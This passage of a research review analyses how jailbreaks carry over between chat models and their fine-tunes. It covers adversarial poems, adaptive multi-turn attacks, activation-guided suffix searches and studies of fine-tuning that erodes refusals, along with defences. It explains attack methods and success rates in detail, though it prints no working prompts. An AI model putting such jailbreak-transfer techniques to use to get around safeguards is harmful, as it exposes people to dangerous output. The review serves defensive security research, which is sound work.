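Those revived prompts show why it matters whether a prompt or a tactic has transferred. A transferred prompt is a fixed text that works unchanged on a second model. A transferred tactic is an approach, such as a fictional persona, that the attacker rewords for each model or adjusts in response to its answers. Anyone can paste a fixed prompt into eight chat services in a few minutes without any skill, so a single forum post can expose all of them at once. Companies can also block the prompt fairly easily once they have seen it. A tactic takes more work because the attacker has to succeed against each service separately, but blocking earlier wording does little to stop it.

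The most direct recent evidence on fixed prompts comes from *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once, unchanged, to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the attempts succeeded. Three language models judged the answers, and people checked a sample and settled disagreements. The poems were not developed on any particular model, so strictly speaking the result shows a shared weakness rather than transfer from one model to another, though the risk to anyone deploying these models is much the same.

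At least one poem, with its wording unchanged, worked on models from five or more companies, even if different poems tended to work on different models. If 62% of all attempts succeeded, at least one poem must have worked on at least 62% of the 25 models, which means 16 or more. No four companies in the test supplied that many models between them.

A follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), used fictional stories instead of poems. The researchers tested the same 25 models plus Gemini 3 Pro, again with a single unadapted message, and reported a success rate of 71.3%. That figure probably overstates the attack's success because, according to the heading of one results table, it comes from the ten best-performing stories of the 40 they wrote.

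The rates also ranged widely, from 33% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% on Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout, and a model's resistance to poems poorly predicted its resistance to stories. At most 10% of the poems had worked on OpenAI's smaller models, but the stories worked on OpenAI's models 35% to 57% of the time. The average for Anthropic's models rose from below 35% with poems to 47.5% with stories. Some of that increase may come from counting only the best stories.

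### Attacks that adapt to the model

Cisco, the network equipment company, tested fixed prompts and adaptive attacks on the same models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports results for fifteen closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts. Separately, an attacker held multi-turn conversations with each model and changed approach in response to its replies. The table gives success rates for seven of the models, rounded to whole percentages.

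| Model | Fixed single prompts | Adaptive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 73 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24 | 43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34 | 88 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34 | 8 |
| Nova Micro | 65 | 31 |

Only about 44 of the 2,006 prompts worked on Claude Opus 4.5 (first column), so no more than that can have worked on all fifteen models. The number may be zero, since two models with the same success rate can be jailbroken by entirely different prompts. The report doesn't count how many prompts worked on every model.

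Adaptation helped a great deal against most of the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Against Amazon's three Nova models, the fixed prompts succeeded more often than the conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) mentions an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, in which conversations succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. The fixed prompts and the conversations were different attacks, so the gap between the columns does not isolate the effect of adaptation.

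Role-play was the most successful of the five tactics that Conley and Chang compared, working in 29.9% of attempts across all fifteen models. Gradual escalation was the least successful, at 20.0%. Success rates varied far more between models than between tactics. For each tactic, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

The two Grok rows in the table are the same model with and without reasoning, and turning reasoning on halved the success rate of the adaptive attacks. This makes the missing details in CERT/CC's April note more of a problem, because two people could test "Grok" in the same week and get different results for the same jailbreak.

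Cisco tested models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, and it deliberately included prompts with high success rates. Its figures count individual attacks, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks each, so the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded may be higher than the figures in the table.

Two months later, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal investigation in which Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also gives success rates of up to 88%. That figure matches the highest result in the May report, which was for Grok and covered many kinds of request. Cisco does not appear to have published a method or success rates for the five-turn test, so the finding rests on press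 reports for now. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, the researchers steered the conversations gradually around each model's restrictions, so what worked across the models would be a tactic rather than a specific prompt.

A claim that testers can break every model doesn't show that the models share a weakness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with most of the leading AI companies, Xander Davies discussed jailbreaks that reliably produce harmful and accurate information over many interactions. A summary of the talk puts the success rate across leading models at 100%. If that figure is right, every one of those models had a weakness, but the team could have used a different jailbreak for each.

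The strongest evidence against automatic transfer comes from a July 2026 test that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques, some from public forums, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four companies' models under the same conditions. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area such as chemical or cyber attacks. They found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two most vulnerable models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

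A prompt that worked on half the requests to Claude Fable 5 would have fallen below the threshold and not been counted. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and reports that for some models an expert who learned from early successes could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Even so, none of the jailbreaks that reliably worked on the weaker pair worked reliably on the stronger pair. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its toolkit could find a jailbreak covering every tested subject on Grok 4.5 for $58, but would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal one for either of the two strongest models. An attacker whose prompt fails on one of those two can save a lot of money by trying it on a weaker rival.

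## One released model and its fine-tunes

*One Leak Away* measures how often a jailbreak found on a released chat model still works after a company fine-tunes that model, a question left open by Meade and colleagues' tests on the two Llama2 models. Tan and colleagues first published the paper in December 2025 and later revised and extended it.

In Tan and colleagues' main tests, the attacker has the base model (the parent) but cannot query the fine-tune, so they must already know which parent the company used. The researchers note that companies often announce this, and give Replit and Phind, which offer coding tools, as examples. They also cite research that identified the parent with over 90% accuracy by querying the finished service. An attacker who does that has already had some contact with the target, so the no-query condition is most realistic when the company has advertised the parent's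 name.

### Forty fine-tunes of eight chat models

The eight parents have between 7 and 13 billion weights. Three come from Meta (Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B), two from Alibaba (Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), and one each from DeepSeek, Google (Gemma-7B) and Baichuan (Baichuan2-7B). All are chat versions, which their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned each parent separately on five public datasets, which gave them forty targets. Two (Alpaca and Dolly) contain general instructions, two contain programming tasks and one contains school mathematics problems. Each has between about 8,000 and 80,000 examples. The training could change every weight, but it was fairly light. It went through each dataset once, in small steps, and took about 45 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on eight high-end processors.

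Before trying any jailbreaks, the researchers sent the models plain harmful requests from AdvBench. Both parents and fine-tunes refused nearly all of them, so an attacker did need a jailbreak to get harmful answers from these forty models. This check matters because some fine-tuning removes a model's refusals altogether, and a harmful answer from such a model would not show that a jailbreak had transferred.

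The main test used 100 AdvBench requests, each with its own jailbreak developed on the parent. The results are transfer success rates, so a prompt counts only if it worked on both the parent and the fine-tune.

### Ordinary suffixes

The first attack was the suffix search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, except that it produced a separate suffix for each request instead of one for many. Suffixes developed on Llama2-7B succeeded on its five fine-tunes 24.4% of the time on average. When Tan and colleagues ran the same search on the fine-tunes, using the fine-tunes' own weights, it succeeded 47.4% of the time. An attacker who developed suffixes without access to a fine-tune could therefore succeed about half as often as one who had its weights.

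The 24.4% looks low partly because the suffixes worked on the parent for only 45% of requests. Of the suffixes that worked on the parent, roughly 54% also worked on the average fine-tune.

The researchers repeated the test with harmful requests from another collection, HarmBench. The table gives success rates in per cent. The third column gives the rates for suffixes developed on Llama2-7B and a version of Vicuna together, then tried on every parent's fine-tunes.

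| Parent | Parent's suffixes, on the parent | Parent's suffixes, on its fine-tunes | Llama2-7B and Vicuna suffixes, on the fine-tunes | Search run directly on the fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 47 | 25.0 | 38.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 28 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 27.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 68 | 24.2 | 2.2 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 63 | 25.2 | 23.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 56 | 17.0 | 10.8 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63 | 31.0 | 3.0 | 62.0 |
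| Gemma-7B | 41 | 16.2 | 10.8 | 41.8 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70 | 40.8 | 21.4 | 68.6 |

The first and last columns never differ by more than two points. A fresh search broke the fine-tunes about as often as it broke their parents, so the extra training made them neither more nor less vulnerable to this attack. However, only about 30% (Qwen-7B) to 58% (Baichuan2-7B) of the suffixes that worked on a parent still worked on its fine-tune.

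Suffixes from a fine-tune's own parent worked much better than suffixes from other models in some cases and hardly better in others. Suffixes from Llama2-7B and Vicuna almost never worked on fine-tunes of Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, while suffixes from those fine-tunes' own parents worked 24% and 31% of the time, respectively. On fine-tunes of DeepSeek-7B, the parent's suffixes did about as well as those from Llama2-7B and Vicuna. A weak attack can't explain the low figures, because the same Llama2-7B and Vicuna suffixes worked 38.4% of the time on fine-tunes of Llama2-7B, one of the models they came from. They worked 1.2% of the time on fine-tunes of Llama2-13B, which agrees with Meade and colleagues, who found no reliable transfer between the two Llama2 sizes.

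In a more systematic comparison, Tan and colleagues developed suffixes on seven base models and tried each set on every model's fine-tunes. The suffixes developed on a fine-tune's own base model always worked best. This is the study's clearest evidence that fine-tunes inherit specific weaknesses, and it didn't require a more sophisticated attack than the one from 2023.

### A stronger attack

Tan and colleagues then built an attack that uses the parent's activations, the values the parent computes as it processes a prompt, to guide its search. This attack was much more successful. The table gives its results on the AdvBench requests, in per cent. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

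| Parent | Worked on the parent | Worked on both parent and fine-tune | Share that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 87 | 69.6 | 80 |
| Llama2-13B | 82 | 62.6 | 76 |
| Llama3-8B | 96 | 75.8 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100 | 89.0 | 89 |
| Qwen-7B | 92 | 71.0 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 86.2 | 86 |
| Gemma-7B | 100 | 67.2 | 67 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 99 | 85.6 | 86 |

For Llama2-7B, the transfer success rate rose from 24.4% to 69.6% for two reasons. The new attack worked on the parent nearly twice as often as ordinary suffixes did, which would have raised the rate to about 47% if the same share of successful prompts had transferred to the fine-tunes. The rest of the gain came from a larger share of prompts transferring. On the HarmBench requests and a third set, average transfer success rates ranged from 54.4% for Gemma-7B's fine-tunes to 93.4% for Baichuan2-7B's.

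The attack also beat the 47.4% that ordinary suffixes achieved with direct access to the Llama2-7B fine-tunes. Because those suffixes are a weaker attack, the comparison doesn't show that access to the parent is as good as access to the fine-tune. When Tan and colleagues let their own attack query the fine-tunes as well, its average rose from 69.6% to 79.4%. An existing attack called AutoDAN, run with full access to the fine-tunes, beat theirs on the descendants of four of the eight parents. Access to the target therefore helps, but an attacker can achieve most of the same success without it.

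Two people checked the automatic judge by reading a random sample of 50 answers that it had counted as successes on one Llama2-7B fine-tune. They classed 37 as specific and usable and 13 as vague or incomplete, and found no gibberish. If that sample is typical, about a quarter of the counted successes were of little practical use to the attacker.

Each request had a single prompt, and the targets were bare models without a product's filters.

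### Adapters, preference training and quantised copies

Many deployers don't retrain all of a model's weights, so Tan and colleagues also tried the stronger attack on other variants of the Alpaca fine-tunes. Some used LoRA adapters, which for Llama2-7B were only about 0.06% of the model's size. Others received reinforcement learning from human feedback after fine-tuning. They also tested fine-tunes quantised at two levels of precision, and a watermark that slightly biases a model's word choice so that its text can be recognised later.

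The table gives transfer success rates in per cent, with the average taken over the eight parents.

| Variant of the Alpaca fine-tune | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.1 | 62–83 |
| LoRA adapter | 77.0 | 66–85 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 66.9 | 54–76 |
| Watermark | 75.9 | 64–85 |
| Quantised to 8 bits | 76.3 | 62–86 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 73.5 | 57–82 |

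With 100 requests per model, a single rate can easily be off by four or five points through chance, so most of these differences could be chance. The exception is reinforcement learning, which lowered the rate for all eight parent models, by between 5 and 13 points. The reward model came ready-made from an open software library, and a company that trained specifically against jailbreaks might lower the rate further.

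The results for quantised copies and adapters are unsurprising, since neither method changes the underlying weights much. But *Snare* (2026), which also tested adapters, as *One Leak Away* did, reports that suffixes developed on base models from three families worked well on those models and had a success rate of zero on versions with LoRA adapters in every family.

The most likely explanation is that the adapters in *Snare* were trained to defend against suffix searches. Even suffixes developed directly on the adapted models failed, whereas the fine-tunes that Tan and colleagues tested showed no such resistance to a direct search. An adapter can apparently protect a model if it is trained to do so, but not if it is trained only to follow instructions. The two experiments also used different attacks, and ordinary suffixes are the more fragile kind.

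### Attacks from one fine-tune to another

Models fine-tuned from the same parent are siblings. Tan and colleagues ran their attack on each of the five Llama2-7B fine-tunes and tried the resulting prompts on the other four. They describe the success as moderate but consistent across all the targets. The attack needs its source model's activations, so an attacker would need a sibling with published weights. Somebody else's public fine-tune could therefore expose a company's model, even if the parent were no longer available for download.

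The stronger attack in the main results also relied on sibling models. The attacker can't query the target but needs at least one other fine-tune of the same parent to learn which prompts survive fine-tuning. With one such practice model, the attack reached 59% on the Alpaca fine-tune of Llama2-7B. Two practice models raised this to 65%, and three to 67%.

Tan and colleagues say that attackers can find suitable practice models on Hugging Face. But in their experiments, they made both the practice models and the targets, using the same settings. A company's private fine-tune may resemble public models less than these targets resembled the practice models.

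The researchers varied some of these conditions. The practice models didn't need to have learned the same kind of task as the target. Against a fine-tune for programming, the attack's success rate was 76% when none of the three practice models was trained for programming, and 72% when one was. The success rate also stayed roughly level when the researchers changed the speed and length of the target's training. Using a different template for the training examples moved it only from 69% to 73%. All of these checks used Llama2-7B, so they are weak evidence of how the other parents would behave.

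### Predicting which prompts will transfer

The attack relies on the idea that the parent's activations contain information about whether a prompt will transfer. To test this, Tan and colleagues generated suffix prompts for 400 AdvBench requests, recorded the parent's activations for each prompt and labelled the prompts by whether they worked on fine-tunes. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that predicts that a prompt will transfer if a weighted sum of its activations passes a threshold.

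The probe was right about three quarters of the time when tested on fine-tunes whose labels were not used to train it, so it had not simply memorised how one model behaved. It was more accurate in the later layers of every parent model. For the last layer of Llama2-7B, its accuracy was 77.4%. An earlier version of the paper gave 91.4% for that layer, possibly because its test was less strict.

Whether the probe's 77.4% accuracy is good depends on what share of its test prompts transferred. In the main suffix experiment on Llama2-7B, 24.4% of prompts did. If the probe's test set had the same mix, always answering "no" would have been right 75.6% of the time, and the probe would have been barely better than that. If half the test prompts had transferred, the same strategy would have scored only 50%, and 77.4% would be a substantial improvement.

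Tan and colleagues don't say in the appendix whether they balanced the transfer probe's test set. They say they balanced the test set for a related probe, which predicts whether a prompt works on the parent itself, and that they generated the transfer probe's prompts in the same way.

A prompt that fails on the parent can't count as transferred, so if the test set included such prompts, a probe could also score well just by detecting them. In the suffix results for Llama2-7B, 45% of prompts worked on the parent and 24.4% worked on both models. Predicting that every prompt that worked on the parent would transfer, and that the rest would not, would be right about 79% of the time without any information about the fine-tune. A cleaner test would use only prompts that worked on the parent and measure how well the probe predicts which of them also work on the fine-tune.

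The attack improved when it relied more on the activations, which is some better evidence that they carry useful information. When Tan and colleagues raised the weight of the probe's signal in the search from 0.2 to 0.8, success on one Llama2-7B fine-tune rose from 56% to 66%. This result covers only one fine-tune and 100 requests, and they don't report the success rate without the signal.

A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness in attacks. Two probes that were more complicated than the linear one were also slightly more accurate, at 82.7% and 80.5%, but attacks guided by them succeeded only 3% and 2% of the time. The linear probe therefore seems to have found a direction in the activations that is useful for an attack. It is much less certain that a company could use it to identify which prompts threaten its fine-tune.

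### When the parent is the wrong one

The case for inheritance depends on whether jailbreaks work better on a fine-tune when they were developed on its own base model rather than a different one. Ordinary suffixes clearly did, but the advantage shrank with the stronger attack. Tan and colleagues developed prompts on each base model and tried them on the Alpaca fine-tunes of the others, and many of these pairings had success rates above 60%.

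Prompts from a fine-tune's own parent succeeded 62% to 83% of the time, so where another model's prompts succeeded more than 60% of the time, using the parent can't have added much more than 20 points. Prompts from Qwen-7B even worked better on DeepSeek-7B's fine-tune than on Qwen-7B's own. Llama2-13B was the worst source, with an average of about 37% on other models' fine-tunes, although the attack had worked on 82% of requests to Llama2-13B itself.

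An earlier version of *One Leak Away* reported almost the opposite. In that version, prompts from Llama2-7B succeeded on 54% to 69% of requests to its five fine-tunes, while prompts from five other base models succeeded on at most 4% of requests to the same fine-tunes. Tan and colleagues concluded at the time that an attacker had to know which base model the target was fine-tuned from.

The attack's search method changed between the two versions. The earlier search worked much like the 2023 suffix search, while the later one produces fairly natural text. A filter that rejects odd-looking prompts stopped none of the later prompts. This is probably the main reason for the change, because readable prompts, such as the jailbreak poems, have also worked well across unrelated models in other experiments.

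However, the earlier comparison used only descendants of Llama2-7B, which resists transferred attacks better than most of these models, while the later one covered the fine-tunes of all eight parents. Running the earlier search on all the later pairs would show how much of the difference comes from the style of the prompts.

If the explanation is right, a fine-tune inherits two kinds of weakness from its parent. Some are specific to the parent's weights, and an attacker has to know which model the parent is to exploit them with a suffix. Others are common to many chat models, and the fine-tune would probably have had them whichever model the company started from. Keeping the parent's name secret would offer some protection against the first kind but very little against the second.

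### Larger models, newer models and commercial fine-tunes

The eight main parent models are small and now old. The newest, Qwen2.5-7B, dates from 2024. Tan and colleagues also tried the stronger attack on a few other sizes. It succeeded between 58% and 85% of the time on fine-tunes of three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. On fine-tunes of models with 70 billion weights, its success rate averaged 59% for Llama2 and 55% for Llama3.

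The two large models were somewhat harder to attack than their smaller versions, whose fine-tunes had attack success rates of 70% and 76%. This was true even though the researchers had the resources to train only LoRA adapters at that size, which should have favoured transfer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that fully fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model might give different results.

Evidence on more recent models is thinner, since the Qwen3 tests by Hofer and colleagues did not compare a parent with its fine-tunes.

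The researchers made all forty main targets themselves, using public datasets and the same light training recipe. A company making a commercial product might train for longer, use private data or add refusal training. The light training may have helped the attacks, as Wang and colleagues suspected of their fully fine-tuned image classifier. Tests with other training speeds and lengths are evidence against this, but they covered only one dataset and one parent model.

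*Antares-Smaug* (2026), by another team, also bears on private fine-tunes, though it covers injections rather than jailbreaks. The attacks insert text into the input of a released model called Laya and several further-trained versions. Average success was 55.8% on the released model, 31.2% on one fine-tune, and 29.5% on a second training run of that fine-tune with a different random seed. It was 21.6% on a multilingual fine-tune and 2.7% on a version whose training data apparently included examples of injections.

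The kinds of attack that worked best on the released model also worked best on the 31.2% fine-tune. Across 45 attack conditions, the rank correlation between the two models was 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. *Antares-Smaug* treats this as a sign that attacks developed on public weights could plausibly work on a company's private fine-tune. That may well be true, but this correlation is weaker evidence than the prompt-by-prompt counts in *One Leak Away*, because two models can be vulnerable to the same kinds of attack and still be jailbroken by different strings.

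## What further fine-tuning does to a model's refusals

A company's fine-tune may give harmful answers because of inheritance or erosion. In inheritance, a jailbreak that worked on the parent model still works on the fine-tune. In erosion, fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, so an attacker can get answers to some harmful requests just by asking, without a jailbreak. Both raise the attack success rate, but an inherited weakness was already there when the company downloaded the model.

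### The same request without the jailbreak

To separate the effect of a jailbreak from the effect of fine-tuning, a tester has to send the fine-tune the same requests without the jailbreak. Suppose a parent model refuses 100 plain requests, and its fine-tune answers 60 of them when the tester adds a jailbreak. If the fine-tune refuses all 100 plain requests, the jailbreak accounts for all 60 answers. If the fine-tune answers 50 of the plain requests, the jailbreak may account for as few as 10.

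The transfer success rate includes requests the fine-tune would have answered without the jailbreak, so it doesn't settle this. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each result when the parent refuses the plain request but answers it with the jailbreak.

| Fine-tune's response to the plain request | Fine-tune's response with the jailbreak | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | Inherited weakness |
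| Answers | Answers | Erosion, and the jailbreak may add nothing |
| Refuses | Refuses | The jailbreak did not carry over |
| Answers | Refuses | Erosion, and the jailbreak's wording triggers a refusal |

Tan and colleagues ran this check, and their fine-tunes refused nearly every harmful request made without a jailbreak, so the erosion of refusals can't explain much of the transfer they measured on AdvBench.

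A fine-tuned model that refuses every harmful request made without a jailbreak could still have weaker refusals than its parent, if a milder jailbreak now works on it. The best evidence against such weakening is that new searches for adversarial suffixes broke the fine-tunes about as often as they broke the parents.

### Harmless data that weakened refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on even common instruction datasets such as Alpaca could weaken its refusals, according to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, an anonymous conference submission.

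The usual training objective helps to explain how harmless data can do this. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) writes it as

$$L_{\mathrm{ft}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ft}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ft}}$ is the company's dataset, $x$ is a request in it, $y$ is the example answer, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. Training reduces $L_{\mathrm{ft}}$ by making the example answers more probable. If the dataset contains no harmful requests and no refusals, the formula doesn't penalise weight changes that make the model refuse less. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that such training disrupts the mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose but possible to restore.

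The anonymous submission measured the loss of refusals directly. Meta's training pipeline isn't public, so the researchers couldn't study how Meta taught Llama 2 to refuse. Instead, they built a substitute by training the Llama 2 base model on 52,000 general conversations and up to 7,774 harmful prompts paired with Llama2-7B-Chat's replies. They then fine-tuned the result on either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of about 16,000 messenger conversations with summaries.

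The researchers tested each model on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests from Qi and colleagues, before and after this fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier judged unsafe. Where they used only some of the safety examples, the figures are for a random selection.

| Model | Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7,774 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 |
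| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 21.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7,774 | 9.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |

Fine-tuning the best-protected 7B model to summarise chats between friends made it about nine times as likely to give an unsafe answer. When the model had only 1,000 safety examples, it was no safer after fine-tuning on Alpaca than one that had never had any. The 7B model without safety examples became slightly safer, so the harmless data didn't simply teach harmful behaviour.

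These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tan and colleagues, who also fine-tuned models on Alpaca but found almost no erosion of refusals. Their parent models had gone through reinforcement learning as well as supervised training, whereas the substitute models had only learned to imitate refusals. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned their models lightly, and used different harmful requests and a different judge. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and neither study isolates their effects.

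Fine-tuning seems to weaken refusals even in models that a major developer has trained to refuse. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, made Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less safe, though harmful training data had a larger effect. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, but a deployer still can't assume that a model with an adapter will keep the original model's refusals.

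### What the rise from 10% to 92% measures

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) report a much larger change in *Decomposed Trust*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on mathematics or programming, and the 7B model's score on their jailbreak measure rose from 10.20% to 91.80% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

For that measure, the researchers gave each model short scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset for testing moral judgement, and asked whether the action described was "wrong" or "not wrong". They added one of five instructions meant to make the model disregard morality. The score is the percentage of immoral actions that the model called "not wrong", averaged over the five instructions, so it doesn't count answers to harmful requests.

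| Model | Before fine-tuning | After mathematics | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, raw text predictor | 10.2 | 91.8 | 32.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, raw text predictor | 22.3 | 31.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 45.1 | 99.4 | 89.9 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 38.3 | 90.1 | 84.1 |

The rise from 10.2% to 91.8% is for the raw text predictor, which had no refusal training to lose. The two chat models are closer to what most companies build on, and their scores rose steeply after both kinds of training. The raw models' scores changed much less consistently. Mathematics training added 82 points for the 7B model but only 9 for the 13B model.

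Asante and colleagues don't report how often the fine-tunes called immoral actions "not wrong" without the added instructions. Without that control, even the chat models' scores have several possible explanations. The fine-tunes may have become more likely to follow the instructions, or mathematics training may have damaged their moral judgement in general. A model that answered "not wrong" to everything would score 100%, with or without a jailbreak.

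Another of their tests is better evidence that fine-tuning erodes refusals, because it used no jailbreak. The researchers gave the models text from real emails at the energy company Enron and checked whether they would supply the email address that came next. With the longest passages, Llama2-7B-Chat refused 77% of the time, its programming fine-tune 59% and its mathematics fine-tune 34%. The 13B chat model refused 58% of the time, and its programming and mathematics fine-tunes refused 46% and 36%. Even the fine-tune that leaked most gave the exact address only 0.3% of the time.

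### Similarity between safety data and company data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* proposes that a model's refusals are more fragile when the data that taught them resembles the data a company later uses for fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers measured the similarity between safety examples and fine-tuning examples by comparing the internal activations they produced in a model without safety training. They then trained separate models on the safety examples most similar to the fine-tuning data, the least similar ones, and a random selection.

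The researchers made eight such comparisons with harmless data, using two sizes of Llama 2, two amounts of safety data, and both Alpaca and SAMSum. Every time, the model fine-tuned with the least similar safety examples was safer, giving unsafe answers 3 to 10 percentage points less often than the one with the most similar. The gap was largest when the 13B model was fine-tuned on SAMSum. It gave unsafe answers 70.0% of the time with the least similar examples and 80.3% with the most similar.

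The random selections fit the theory less well, since they should have fallen between the other two but did worst in three of the four Alpaca comparisons. The scores mostly differ by multiples of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 test requests, so chance could easily shift any score by a few points. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. For the 7B model, using all 7,774 safety examples instead of a random 1,000 lowered the rate of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca by 24 points.

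Deployers can rarely choose a base model this way because providers seldom publish their safety data. The submission suggests that companies that host fine-tuning could make the comparison themselves and recommend a model for each customer's dataset.

### Fine-tuning that protects a model

A deployer can also add harmful requests paired with refusals to its training data. In the anonymous submission, when these examples made up 3% of the data, the best-protected 7B model's rate of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on SAMSum was 2.7%, compared with 29.7% without them. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it was 21.7%, compared with 32.3%.

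Tan and colleagues tried the same method against jailbreaks developed on the parent model, and it helped much less. The average transfer success rate fell from 69.6% to 66.6% on Llama2-7B's fine-tunes and from 67.2% to 51.6% on Gemma-7B's. The two studies used different models and may have added different amounts of safety data, but the contrast suggests that a company can restore many of the refusals lost in fine-tuning and still leave most of the weakness the model inherited from its parent.

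Training on jailbreaks themselves can have a larger effect. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, recorded which of thousands of jailbreak prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection worked on Llama 3.1 8B. They also analysed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into separate features. Of the 100 features most strongly associated with success, successful prompts activated an average of 10.2 and unsuccessful prompts 5.3.

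They then trained LoRA adapters on 8,012 prompts so that successful jailbreaks would produce features more like those of unsuccessful ones. On another 1,988 held-out prompts, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 7%.

The model refused 3.0% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 3.5% before, so it had not simply started refusing everything. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. Suresh and colleagues report that about 90% of the held-out jailbreaks that had worked no longer did. Those that still worked would make up only about 4% of the held-out prompts, not 7%. Roughly fifty prompts that had previously failed therefore seem to have worked on the new model, perhaps because of random variation in its answers.

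The held-out prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts and probably used many of the same tactics. The paper's main text reports no test against a different kind of attack, such as a suffix search on the retrained model or an attacker who adapts to its answers. Such a test matters because Meade and colleagues' imitation of Llama2-7B-Chat also refused ordinary harmful requests reliably, yet a suffix search quickly jailbroke it. The drop to 7% therefore shows that fine-tuning can block unseen prompts similar to the training prompts, but it is weak evidence that fine-tuning can block other kinds of attack.

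### What a parent's test results tell a deployer

If a jailbreak works on the parent model, the deployer should assume it may work on the fine-tune until a test shows otherwise. But the parent's attack success rate is a poor estimate of the fine-tune's, because the share of jailbreaks that carry over varies widely with the attack and the model.

Good results for the parent are less informative about the fine-tune. The best-protected 7B model refused nearly every plain harmful request before it was fine-tuned on Alpaca, and answered a third of them afterwards. A jailbreak that fails on the parent may also work on the fine-tune, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Published transfer success rates don't measure how often this happens, because they leave out every prompt that failed on the parent.

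The deployer therefore has to test its own model, first by giving the parent and the fine-tune the same plain harmful requests. If the fine-tune answers more of them, fine-tuning has weakened its refusals, and the deployer can add safety examples and retrain before trying the jailbreaks known to work on the parent. Small tests can miss a real problem, because a model that answers 3% of harmful requests still has about a one in twenty chance of refusing all 100 in a test. A model that answers 1% has about the same chance of refusing all 300 in a larger test. The deployer also needs to repeat the tests whenever it retrains on new data, since mathematics and programming data had quite different effects on the same Llama 2 models.

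## Why some attacks transfer and others do not

A deployer could do much less testing if it knew which jailbreaks were likely to transfer to its model. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) proposes predicting transfer from how reliably a jailbreak works on the source model and how similarly the source and target models represent ordinary text. The researchers tested both predictors on open models, then tried to increase transfer by making one model more like another.

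### Similar models and strong jailbreaks

The 20 models came from Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families and had from 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. Each model received the same 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests. It answered every prompt ten times, which gave about two million answers across all the models. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and as helpful as possible).

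A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest. A prompt that gets one fully harmful answer and nine refusals therefore has a success of 1 but a strength of 0.1.

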